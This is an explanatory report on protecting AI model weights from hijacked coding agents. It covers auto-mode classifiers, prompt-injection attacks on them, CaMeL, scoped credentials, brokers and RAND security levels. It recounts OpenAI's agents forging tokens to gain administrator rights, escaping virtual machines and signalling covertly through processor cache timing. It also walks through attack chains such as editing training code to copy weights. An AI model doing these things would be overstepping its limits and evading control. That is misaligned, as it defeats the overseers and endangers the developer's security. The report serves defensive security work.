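The Frontier Model Forum suggests that approvals users click through may create only an illusion of oversight. It also considers human review of every output impractical when many agents work in parallel. At an AI developer running thousands of agents at once, human approval can cover only a few kinds of action.

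### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a classifier model makes most of these decisions by judging an action before it takes effect. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. It is also the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, so its strengths and weaknesses directly affect the company's internal agents.

Anthropic describes the process as follows:

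1. The harness lets the agent read files, search them and edit the project without consulting the classifier.
2. For most other actions, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning through it, and makes the final decision.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

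The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. Planted text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent can't use explanations to influence its decision. If a web page tells the agent to send a password to a stranger, the classifier receives only the attempt to send it and the user's messages, in which the user never asked for this.

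Auto mode missed about 17% of the 52 real overeager actions Anthropic had collected. With so few examples, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, which resemble theft more closely than the overeager actions do. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

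In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. This is strong evidence for auto mode over ordinary clicking through approval prompts, but weak evidence about how a careful reviewer with time to think would perform. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

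Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, looking at sessions that its safety system had already flagged. A harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, counting only actions at least as serious, on Anthropic's scale, as deleting rows from a production database. The rates among all sessions are probably much lower. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The comparison could also mislead if the safety system flags different kinds of session in each mode. If it flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, for instance, the share of harmful ones would be lower there even if auto mode were no safer.

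Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found weaknesses in the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, including whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of a cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action. If an account like that held checkpoints, the role would probably have given Claude access to them too.

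### Two attacks on auto mode

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute showed that an attacker could take over an agent by planting text in a code library that the agent had been asked to check for security flaws. The text led the agent to run the attacker's code on the user's machine. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that the attack worked with the standard settings of Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's automatic review. The tests included Claude Sonnet 5, which had resisted every attack in Trajectory Labs' evaluation with auto mode on. Anthropic had not answered ITPro's request for comment by publication.

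The institute argues that limiting an agent's autonomy won't fully solve the problem. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code, which would rule out most coding agents. The demonstration supports a narrower conclusion, because it defeated the default settings on an ordinary machine. It doesn't show that the attacker could have reached anything valuable from a sandbox with no credentials and no network.

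In August, Johann Rehberger exploited a different weakness. He got Claude Code, running Opus 5, to download and unpack an archive, then run code that loaded one of his files without Claude noticing. Willison (2026) reports that Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate, somewhat above the 10 successes in 15 runs (67%). In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped it.

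Willison later accepted a reader's correction that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attack is still relevant to planted content, since the harmful part arrived in a file that an outsider had written. It also points to a limit in the classifier's design, which lets it examine a harmful script that the agent writes, but if the script arrives in a download, the classifier is shown only the command to run it.

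Willison had anticipated a similar problem when Anthropic published its results. A library's documentation might tell users to fetch files with a malicious tool before running the tests. The instruction would look like normal setup, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch it.

Anthropic already concedes part of this in its May post, which describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". Rehberger similarly recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping credentials away from them. The disagreement is mostly about the default, since many users will turn on auto mode without adding a sandbox.

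### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and outside communication. A designer needs to remove only one of the three, and Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes this approach by limiting outgoing requests, but it doesn't remove planted text, which can still make an answer wrong.

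Meta proposed a broader test in October 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The main difference from the trifecta is that changing something counts as much as sending something out.

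Suppose a research agent at an AI company reads new papers, compares their methods with the company's own code and submits jobs to the training cluster to try them out. This agent fails both tests. Its designers could remove one of the properties in several ways, each with a drawback.

| Change | What the agent loses | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Block outside connections for the agent and its jobs, and supply papers from an internal copy | The ability to look things up on the web | Make the agent submit a harmful job or alter code |
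| Have a separate agent read the papers and pass on only numbers and fixed choices | Ideas that don't fit the form | Supply false numbers |
| Allow only public code and small public models | Work on the company's own models | Waste computing time |

The first change avoids the trifecta but doesn't meet the Rule of Two, because the agent can still submit jobs. The stricter rule makes sense here because a job may run under an account with more access than the agent has, and might also be able to contact the internet if the company blocked only the agent's own connections.

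Separating the agent that reads papers from the agent that submits jobs is more promising, but it works only if the first agent must report in a narrow form. A free-form summary can include a planted instruction. Anthropic warns that the second agent may trust the summary more than the original paper, because the summary came from one of the company's own agents.

If the company leaves all three properties in place, the Rule of Two requires human supervision, but approvals become less reliable with repetition. A person might read one request a day to run a new kind of job but not 50 requests to repeat a familiar one. Another option, which the Frontier Model Forum suggests for higher-risk work, is to grant each permission only while a task needs it. The company could withdraw the research agent's access to private code before the agent opens a paper, but the agent would also need to start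 with a fresh context, since the old one would still contain any code it had read.

### Tracking where data came from with CaMeL

CaMeL is a design that tries to keep untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions at all. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, and no outside text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
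2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. If the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter passes the document to a second model that has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these records against a policy and blocks the action or asks the user if the policy forbids it.

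In simplified form, when a step combines the values *x* and *y* into a new value *z*, the records follow two rules:

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

When two values are combined, the result keeps a record of all their sources, and only people allowed to see both values may see it. If an agent merges a public paper's results with private test scores, the merged table stays private. A policy can then block the agent from sending the table to anyone not allowed to read it, even if the paper's text persuades the agent to try.

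The research agent's user might ask it to find the learning rate (a training setting) in each of three papers and test a small model with each rate. The planning model writes a program that fetches the papers, extracts a number from each and submits three jobs. A paper with a planted instruction to copy a checkpoint can't add a fourth job, because nothing in the paper can change the program. The paper could still supply a false learning rate, so the policy might allow a number from a paper to be used as a setting but never allow a paper's text to be used as the job's code or the destination for its results.

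The Frontier Model Forum stresses that CaMeL enforces its policies when the program runs, without relying on a model to detect an attack. The guarantee depends on the quality of the policies. It also applies only to the agent's actions and not to the truth of its answers, so a summary of a misleading document may still be misleading.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks such as handling email and making bank payments. With CaMeL's guarantees in place, the agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a modest loss for the protection gained. But AgentDojo doesn't cover most of the attack routes that worked in the GitInject study, so good results on it are weak evidence about coding agents on real systems.

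CaMeL is poorly suited to open-ended coding because the plan usually depends on what the agent reads. An engineer who asks why a job keeps crashing can't say in advance which files matter or what the fix will be. The agent has to read each error message to decide what to try next. The planning model therefore has to see those messages, which lets whoever wrote the library that produced them influence the plan.

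Running code causes a second difficulty. The interpreter can follow values through its own short program, but once it starts a build tool or an installer, it can't trace which inputs affected which outputs. To be safe, it would have to label everything the tool produced as untrusted, and as private as the most private file the tool could read. Before long, most of the project would carry both labels. A strict policy would then block ordinary work or send the engineer a stream of approval requests.

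CaMeL suits narrower jobs better. An agent that labels bug reports or collects settings from papers can follow a plan written in advance and rarely needs to run unfamiliar code. An AI developer could use CaMeL for those jobs and put its general coding agents in sandboxes, though the general agents are more likely to hold an engineer's credentials.

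## Keeping weight storage out of reach of agents' credentials

General coding agents often work with an engineer's credentials, and neither a sandbox nor a classifier stops every misuse of those credentials. An AI developer therefore has to set up its accounts so that even a fully hijacked agent neither holds nor can obtain a credential that gives access to weight storage.

### Why a ban on direct reads falls short

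Denying agents' accounts permission to read checkpoints is worthwhile, but a hijacked agent may still reach a checkpoint through a more privileged account, as in the example of the build job. If the agent's user administers the storage, the agent could change the permissions.

A rule on the main checkpoint store also doesn't cover copies kept elsewhere. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists less secure copies of sensitive data and weaker alternative logins among the ways to bypass a company's main defences. In July 2026, OpenAI had to remove such copies from its research locations.

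To meet the goal, a company has to cut every chain of access that leads from an agent to a checkpoint.

### An identity and a token for each task

When an agent acts under an engineer's account, a storage service cannot distinguish the two. If the agent has its own account, the company can deny it access to checkpoints that the engineer is allowed to read. Logs then show which of them opened a file, and security staff can shut off the agent without locking out the engineer.

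The agent shouldn't gain access that its user lacks, either. A sensible rule allows an action only if the permissions of the user, the agent and the task all include it:

allowed = *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(task)

Suppose an engineer is allowed to use two code repositories, a log store, and a checkpoint store. The company lets coding agents use repositories and logs but never checkpoints. If an agent's task is to fix a bug in one of the repositories, the agent may use only that repository.

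This works only if the agent can't use its user's credentials. An agent running in the engineer's own session can usually read her token from a file and use it instead of its own. The company therefore has to run the agent on another machine or in a sandbox that hides those files.

An identity service can issue each task a token that works with one service, permits a few actions and soon expires. A token that allows reading one repository for 15 minutes is nearly useless to a thief who finds it in a log the next day. Such tokens offer less protection while an attacker still controls the agent, because the agent can use the token immediately and request another for as long as the task is open.

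How well narrow tokens limit access also depends on the software that issues them. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents shared an ordinary credential for the company's package server. According to OpenAI, an agent used it to get a genuine refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The agent submitted the refresh token with a forged access token that listed administrator rights. The forged token's signature was invalid, but the server returned a new token with the same rights and a valid signature. On July 9, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server, agents obtained anonymous tokens from it that were valid for a year.

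A similar flaw in a company-wide identity service could turn any agent's token into one for weight storage. Weight storage should therefore have its own token issuer, which agents can't contact, and should reject tokens from any other issuer.

### Secrets that the agent never sees

Some services accept only a long-lived password or key. A company can keep such a secret in a proxy, a program outside the agent's sandbox that forwards the agent's requests. The agent sends each request without the secret, and the proxy checks it, adds the secret and returns the service's response. Microsoft's researchers found an API key in the environment variables of Claude Code's GitHub action. The key would not have been there if the action had used a proxy.

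A hijacked agent can still use a key it never sees. If the proxy held a storage key and forwarded every request, the agent could download all the checkpoints that the key opens, making the proxy another confused deputy. The proxy has to restrict what the agent can request, for example by letting the agent read a repository's issues but not change its settings. A key to weight storage shouldn't be in an agent's proxy at all.

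The key can also come back in the response, because some web services repeat the request they received. OpenAI lists "bearer reflection" among the ways its agents captured credentials. The term usually refers to this kind of echo, although OpenAI doesn't explain what the agents did. A proxy can guard against it by adding each key only to requests for one exact address and deleting the key from any response.

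### A separate account and network for weights

Cloud providers let a company divide its systems into accounts with separate administrators. An intruder who becomes an administrator of an account that holds both checkpoints and ordinary research tools can grant itself access to the checkpoints. If the company keeps them in a separate account with its own administrators and secrets, tokens like those OpenAI's agents stole don't give access to the checkpoints unless somebody has linked the accounts.

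Software updates are an easily overlooked path to the weights. If the company's general build system can install software in the weights account, anyone who controls the build system can run code in that account. It is safer for the account's own staff to review new software and then fetch it themselves.

The machines that hold weights also need a separate network, which agents can reach only through a few services built for the purpose. Agents must not be able to change that network's rules, because anyone who controls an account that can edit the rules can remove the boundary.

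### Encryption keys and approved code

Encrypting checkpoints does little by itself against a stolen credential, because storage services usually decrypt a file automatically for any account with permission to read it. Encryption helps much more if a separate service holds the keys and releases them only to approved machines running approved code. A typical design has five steps:

1. As a machine starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
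2. The hardware signs the hash, together with a random number from the key service. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.
3. The key service checks the signature and looks for the hash on its list of approved software.
4. If both checks pass, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only this machine can read.
5. The machine decrypts the checkpoint and loads the model.

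Engineers call the signed report an attestation. With this design, an attacker who has copied the encrypted file and stolen an engineer's token still can't read the weights.

After the fifth step, the weights are in the machine's memory in readable form. Confidential computing protects them and the program using them by having the hardware encrypt or isolate the memory, so that even someone who controls the machine, such as its administrator, can't read it. An ordinary sandbox doesn't do this, because it protects the machine from the program inside it. Confidential computing would matter in a break-in like the one at OpenAI, where the agents took full control of a machine.

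Chips with these features are already on sale, but Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of weight security, thinks they need more research before they can protect AI clusters against the strongest attackers. He wants public money for confidential computing, attestation and protection against timing attacks, in which a program infers secrets from how long operations take. OpenAI's tests give some support to the concern about timing. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents that OpenAI had told to attack its safeguards passed messages to each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. Programs that share a chip may therefore be less separate than they appear, although the agents didn't read any weights this way.

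Another limit of attestation is that it establishes which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. Better hardware won't change this. If an approved program contains a line that uploads the weights, the key service will still release the key.

This limit is especially important for training code. The hash may cover the operating system and the Python interpreter, but the interpreter may then download a training script from a shared repository, which the hash doesn't cover. An agent that can edit the script can control what happens to the weights without the key service detecting the change. The list of approved software has the same weakness if the build system adds each new version automatically.

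### Two people for each export

Weights sometimes have to leave their protected network, perhaps to go to a new data centre. A company can require two people to approve each export, as Anthropic does for some actions. An agent should never count as one of the two. The approval should cover one checkpoint, one destination and a limited time. Both people should confirm it on a separate device, such as a hardware security key, because a hijacked agent in an engineer's session might otherwise approve the export in her name.

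The rule also has to cover actions that could have the same effect as an export, such as letting an outside account read the storage, adding software to the approved list or appointing a new administrator.

A second approver adds little if neither person reads the request. In the study of approval prompts, 13.6% of the paid testers refused a dangerous command. If two such testers had judged it independently and either could block it, they would have stopped it about 25% of the time (1 − 0.864²). Exports should be rare enough for approvers to do much better. If a company needs dozens of exports a day, it would be better off moving the work to where the weights are.

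### A broker for fine-tuning

Suppose an engineer asks her agent to fine-tune a model on a set of bug reports. The agent needs the result of the training but not the weights themselves, so it sends the job to a broker, a service that accepts only certain kinds of request.

| What the agent sends | What the broker checks |
|---|---|
| A token for this task | The token is genuine and current, and the engineer may fine-tune this model |
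| The model's name | The model is open to her project |
| A dataset's identifier and hash | The dataset is in an approved store and nobody has changed it |
| The name of a training recipe | The recipe is on the approved list |
| Settings, such as the learning rate | Each is a number within fixed limits |

The agent can't specify a command, a file location or a destination for the results. Like the agent, the broker can't read checkpoints. It puts the approved request in a queue, and a training machine inside the weights account collects it.

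Only that machine opens the weights. It sends its attestation to the key service, receives the key for this one checkpoint, decrypts the weights and trains the model. It then encrypts the new checkpoint and saves it to weight storage.

The agent gets back a job number, error measurements from training, test scores and a name for the new model. It can use that name to send the model questions through an inference server, but it can't download the model.

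Even these numbers could carry stolen data. If the broker returns at most 10 kilobytes per job, leaking a 1 TB checkpoint would take 100 million jobs. But a 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes and would fit in a single reply, so the training program shouldn't be able to read the key. The encrypted files should also be impossible to download from outside the weights account, so that a leaked key would be useless on its own.

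The broker protects the weights from theft, but a hijacked agent could still waste computing time or choose a dataset that makes the model worse.

OpenAI uses a comparable arrangement to stop dangerous jobs. Its *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an ID and that the inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room is unavailable, the engine refuses all requests.

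OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is decentralised and changes too often to be a good place for critical protections. By the same reasoning, a broker's checks should be in software that agents can't edit. But Control Room governs the output of models running on OpenAI's own systems, so it wouldn't by itself stop somebody who had copied a checkpoint from running it elsewhere.

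### When the agent can edit the training code

Researchers change their training code constantly, so a company might let the broker's recipe run the latest version from a shared repository. If the agent can edit that repository, the design fails:

1. Planted text leads the agent to add a few lines to the training script.
2. The agent sends the broker an ordinary request. The token, model, dataset and settings are all valid, so every check passes.
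3. The training machine attests to its base software, which nobody has altered, and receives the key.
4. The machine loads the weights and runs the edited script, which copies them to a place the attacker can read.

The agent never saw a credential for weight storage, but it used one through the script.

One remedy is to run only code that somebody other than the agent and its user has reviewed. The reviewer approves a particular version, the broker records its hash, and the training machine will not run anything else. The review has to include configuration files and outside libraries, since changing either could have the same effect as changing the code. This suits code that rarely changes. If an engineer tries 20 variants a day and each takes ten minutes to review, a colleague spends more than three hours a day on them and may still miss well-disguised code that copies the weights.

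The other remedy is to isolate the script, since it may be hostile. The training machine runs it in a sandbox with no network connection or credentials. A small program outside the sandbox supplies the weights, then collects the new checkpoint and a fixed list of numbers. The script can read the weights but can't send them anywhere. Agents can't edit the small program, and it changes so rarely that two people can review each new version carefully.

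A hostile script might escape from its sandbox. OpenAI's attacking agents escaped from their virtual machines, and Engadget reports that OpenAI has since disclosed and fixed the flaws. The training machine should therefore have no route out of the weights network, so that an attacker who escapes the sandbox would still need to find a second flaw.

The script might also hide one model's weights inside another model's checkpoint. If the company then published the second model, it would publish the hidden weights too. To prevent this, each new checkpoint should have the strictest restrictions that apply to any model the job could read, until two people agree to relax them.

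For everyday experiments, isolation is more practical, with review for the small program and anything that leaves the weights network. Some experiments can also avoid running the agent's code near the weights. Instead, the code sends batches of examples to a fixed training service, which updates the model and returns only the error measurements. This lets a researcher change the data, the order of the examples and many settings, but not the model's architecture.

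### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

On July 20, OpenAI began requiring every job in the affected research environment to run in a micro virtual machine, which has its own operating-system kernel. The containers it had used before share the host machine's kernel, and the agents had used a known flaw in that kernel to take over a machine the previous day. OpenAI at first denied the jobs all outbound connections. It also blocked the creation of new public entry points and cut off the jobs' access to the package server, which it later removed from the environment.

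OpenAI locked down checkpoints with restricted storage and new keys, but only for the model family mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A new key protects a file from someone who stole the old key, unless that person has already copied and decrypted the file.

OpenAI later extended some protections to other models, announcing "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable ones in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7. For Astra, its upcoming model, the company paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra's checkpoints have encryption and stricter access controls, and that OpenAI restricted the model's internal use for a time before giving more staff access to it as a coding agent. The card's account of these safeguards doesn't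 explain who can obtain the keys or whether a machine has to attest to its software first, so it is hard to judge how well the encryption would protect against a stolen credential.

The plan of action in OpenAI's technical report goes further on networks:

- High-risk jobs may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service.
- Two independent layers of network controls surround those jobs, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster.
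- Technical controls stop jobs from changing their own network limits.
- Monitoring looks for unusually large transfers, and decoys alert staff to intruders.
- OpenAI's own models will regularly attack the environment to check that these limits hold.

OpenAI says it aims to leave even an intruder who controls a whole cluster with few or no ways out. The plan's security measures are useful protections for weights, but they don't include rules on who may open a checkpoint. They mainly address agents that escape from experiments, rather than coding agents that run under the account of an engineer with legitimate access to weights.

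OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the isolation rules to software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. Such software could include a program that grades an agent's answers, which a hijacked agent might otherwise use to escape its sandbox.

In October, OpenAI went further and restarted frontier training without internet access. Its agents now use an "offline world" of saved web pages, according to Engadget. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that agents the company used to attack its own defences in tests had found new paths to the internet. An agent that follows text planted in a saved page should have no direct way to send anything to the attacker.

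Comparable disclosures from other companies are scarce. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, after its own security incidents, Anthropic introduced a system that combines automated misuse monitoring with a policy of not retaining customers' data. That system concerns customers' use of Claude, not access to its checkpoints. Nevo cites version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, in which the company planned to apply the second of RAND's five security levels to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. A target level doesn't show whether an agent's credentials can be used to reach a checkpoint.

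### The cost to researchers who need weights

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in research clusters, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. A significant number of Astra jobs were still paused on August 18, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its large training run restarted on August 28. Monitoring also takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers. These delays and computing demands come from a much broader effort to contain models, so they probably overstate what protecting weight storage alone would require.

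Most agents never need the weights, so denying them access to the files should cause little disruption once the accounts are set up properly. The disruption is greater for researchers who work with weights every day, and its extent depends on how much of their work they can do through an interface.

| Job | What could replace access to the files | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | An interface for questions and answers | Tests that examine the model's internal values |
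| Routine fine-tuning | A broker with approved recipes | New training methods |
| Common interpretability studies | A service that returns or alters chosen internal values | Experiments that need new code |
| Writing serving code | A small stand-in model, then a supervised test on the real one | Faults that appear only at full size |
| Designing new architectures | Small public models for early tests | Most full-scale work |

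An interpretability service needs a limit on how much data it returns, because a model's internal values can reveal its weights. Part of a model may multiply a list of *n* numbers, *x*, by a matrix of weights, *W*, to give *y* = *Wx*. Someone who knows *n* linearly independent inputs and their outputs can solve for *W* exactly. But those outputs together contain as many numbers as *W*, so a limit far below the size of the model would prevent anyone from recovering most of the weights this way.

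Nevo argues that companies should harden every interface to weights, including those their own staff use. He suggests rate limits and vetted interfaces for most uses, and a network with no outside connection for work that needs the most freedom. A researcher could use a coding agent on that network as long as the agent's model also ran there. She would have to wait for new packages and papers, and someone would have to check any results before they left the network. Text planted in a paper could still make the agent sabotage an experiment, but the agent would have no outside connection to send the weights through.

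Competition makes these delays harder to accept. Nevo warns that a company will put itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security and its rivals don't. OpenAI accepted several weeks of delay after a serious incident, and it plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access. Neither decision shows whether a company would guard against a theft that nobody is known to have attempted if doing so permanently slowed down the researchers who use weights every day.

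## What weight-security frameworks say about hijacked agents

Companies and researchers often describe the security of model weights using five levels that RAND set out in 2024. RAND wrote them before AI developers handed much of their engineering to agents, and its overview of each level covers people, devices and software but not agents that hold credentials. Many of the measures in these levels could still stop a hijacked agent, but only if a company applies them to agents as strictly as to staff.

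### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can. The report defines a security level for each class and lists the measures a company would need at that level, in addition to those for the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of added measures |
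|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks | Least privilege, multifactor authentication, limits on sharing accounts |
| SL2 | Moderate-effort or untargeted attacks by professional hackers | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights through restricted interfaces, approval by several people, decoys |
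| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND is less confident about SL5, the highest level. It says systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024. It also describes its lists of measures as guidance, not a complete standard, so a company can't prove that it is secure by implementing every measure.

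To choose the measures, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Experts helped score each vector from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it in a single operation. They assumed the target was an average technology company with about SL1 protection. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it was meant to stop.

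This scoring counts an attack as a success if it helps the attacker advance toward the weights, even if it doesn't reach them. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count. Hijacking an agent with an engineer's access to the training cluster would therefore be a success, but hijacking a triage agent that can only label issues usually wouldn't.

### Prompt injection in RAND's list

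One of the 38 vectors is "prompt-triggered code execution", in which an attacker writes a prompt that gets a model able to run code to bypass its restrictions. RAND's example is MathGPT, which used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code. An attacker got the model to write code that exposed the application's environment variables. Researchers later took API keys from coding agents in a similar way.

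RAND left out "prompt injection unrelated to code execution" because it considered such attacks less likely to be part of a weight theft. That distinction was reasonable when most models could only produce text, but it is harder to apply to agents, which can do a lot of damage through built-in tools. In Microsoft's test of Claude Code's GitHub action, the agent obtained an API key with its file-reading tool. An agent with a tool for managing cloud storage could give an outside account access to a checkpoint without running any of the attacker's code.

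The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that they were very uncertain about AI-specific attacks, and RAND called for more research. It also expected its recommendations in this area to change quickly.

Other vectors in the 2024 list cover much of what a hijacked agent would do after the injection, including using exposed credentials, expanding illegitimate access and finding less secure copies of the weights. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain unprotected secrets, such as passwords and keys. An agent that searched a company's repositories for credentials would exploit an old weakness, but it could search much faster than a person.

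Experts also told RAND about "break glass" access, which lets certain staff open sensitive systems in an emergency or for legal reasons. Some of these people can obtain all the encryption keys, even in systems with several layers of protection. If one of them ran an agent under the same account, a hijacker might have a more direct path to the weights.

### The case that the levels miss hijacked agents

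RAND treats the number of people with authorised access to weights as a critical part of insider risk. Some of its experts thought weights couldn't be secure unless that number fell to something like the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Counting the people with access to weights can be misleading when agents inherit that access. Suppose 20 employees may open checkpoints, and each runs ten agents under their own account. The count is still 20, but 200 agents also have access, and any of them may read text written by strangers. Cutting the number of authorised employees to ten would still leave 100 agents with access, while giving the agents separate accounts that can't open checkpoints would remove it from all 200.

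Measures designed to catch disloyal staff may also miss a hijacked agent. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reproduces part of SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. The catalogue's entry on insider threats recommends using personnel records, because conflicts with colleagues and other signs of discontent often precede insider crimes. An agent hijacked by a malicious bug report would show no such signs beforehand, because the hijacking happens when it reads the report.

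Grading attackers by their resources is also a problem, because a hijacked agent may give an attacker with little money the access of an insider. Anyone with a GitHub account can plant an instruction in a public issue, and an engineer's agent might follow it. Yet RAND's threat model for SL2 doesn't include insiders, who first appear at SL3 alongside criminal syndicates.

Under RAND's own method, if amateurs can feasibly hijack agents that have useful permissions, defences against hijacking would belong at SL1, with other defences against amateurs. The scores also apply to a single operation, and RAND notes that many attempts make at least one success more likely. Planting text takes so little effort that one attacker can try many times.

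Even if hijacking an agent takes few resources, the attacker still needs a route to weight storage and a way to copy out a very large file. The objection is strongest if the hijacked agent can work out those steps for itself, as OpenAI's agents worked out how to move through the company's research environment. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo likewise expects AI models to increasingly help less-resourced attackers.

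A third difficulty is that RAND mainly treats the model as something to steal. It considers five settings in which a company has to protect a model, including internal deployment, where the company runs the model for its own use. The concern is that an attacker might copy the weights from the machines involved. But a model used internally may also power an agent with credentials for other machines. An attacker could use that agent to steal a different model, so protecting only the agent's own weights wouldn't be enough.

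### The case that the levels already cover them

Most of RAND's measures apply whether a person or a program misuses an account. Least privilege applies from SL1 up, and an agent doesn't need to read checkpoints to fix a bug. SL1 also restricts account sharing. RAND may have been thinking of colleagues who share an account, but an agent working under an engineer's account creates the same problem, because the company can't easily tell which of them did what.

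RAND's reasoning for SL3 applies well to hijacked agents. RAND tells companies to assume that an attacker has unexpected access, and explains that insider defences also help against outsiders who impersonate employees or take over their devices. An outsider who controls an employee's agent is in nearly the same position, so these defences work against prompt injection through coding agents whether or not RAND predicted it.

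The restricted interfaces at SL3 are especially useful. Authorised users may work with weights only through software that makes illegitimate copying harder. The code that accesses the weights should offer only simple operations and rely on as little outside code as possible. RAND argues that these interfaces make limiting access less disruptive, because researchers can keep working without direct access to the files.

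This should protect the weights however a company classifies its agents. An agent that counts as a user has to go through the restricted interface, and one that counts as software is far too complicated and unpredictable to meet the requirements for code that handles weights directly.

This reply's weakness is that it assumes a company has fully met the level. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If two independent layers each let through one attack in ten, together they would let through one in a hundred. But if both layers check the same engineer's credential, a hijacked agent that can use that credential will pass both every time, so a company with several layers against an outside hacker may effectively have only one against its own agent.

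Companies may also fall short of lower security levels that they expect to meet. SL2 requires them to keep weights off local devices and monitor every copy. But Thiergart reported weights on researchers' laptops in 2025, and OpenAI's first sweep in July 2026 missed a checkpoint.

### Testing the levels against the five links

For each step from planted text to stolen weights, the table lists a RAND measure that could help and the lowest level at which that measure appears. Other measures may also help. The last column is an inference from the attacks and defences described so far.

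| Link | Measure | Level | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted content reaches an agent | Detection of adversarial inputs | SL3 | The text looks like ordinary technical advice |
| The model follows it | Training on adversarial examples | SL2 | An attacker adapts the text until it works |
| The harness exposes or uses a credential | Least privilege | SL1 | The agent needs a powerful credential for its task |
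| The credential leads to weight storage | Restricted interfaces and approval by several people | SL3 | An agent can edit code that runs near the weights |
| The weights leave the network | Hardware limits on output | SL4 | The attacker finds a route that the limit doesn't cover |

The measures for the first two links reduce successful injections but can't be relied on to stop them all. In Anthropic's tests, the attacking program Shade often got past both training and probes. RAND lists these measures as ways to make the protected model more resilient, but a company would have to apply them to every model that runs an internal agent, including older or smaller models whose weights it doesn't consider worth protecting.

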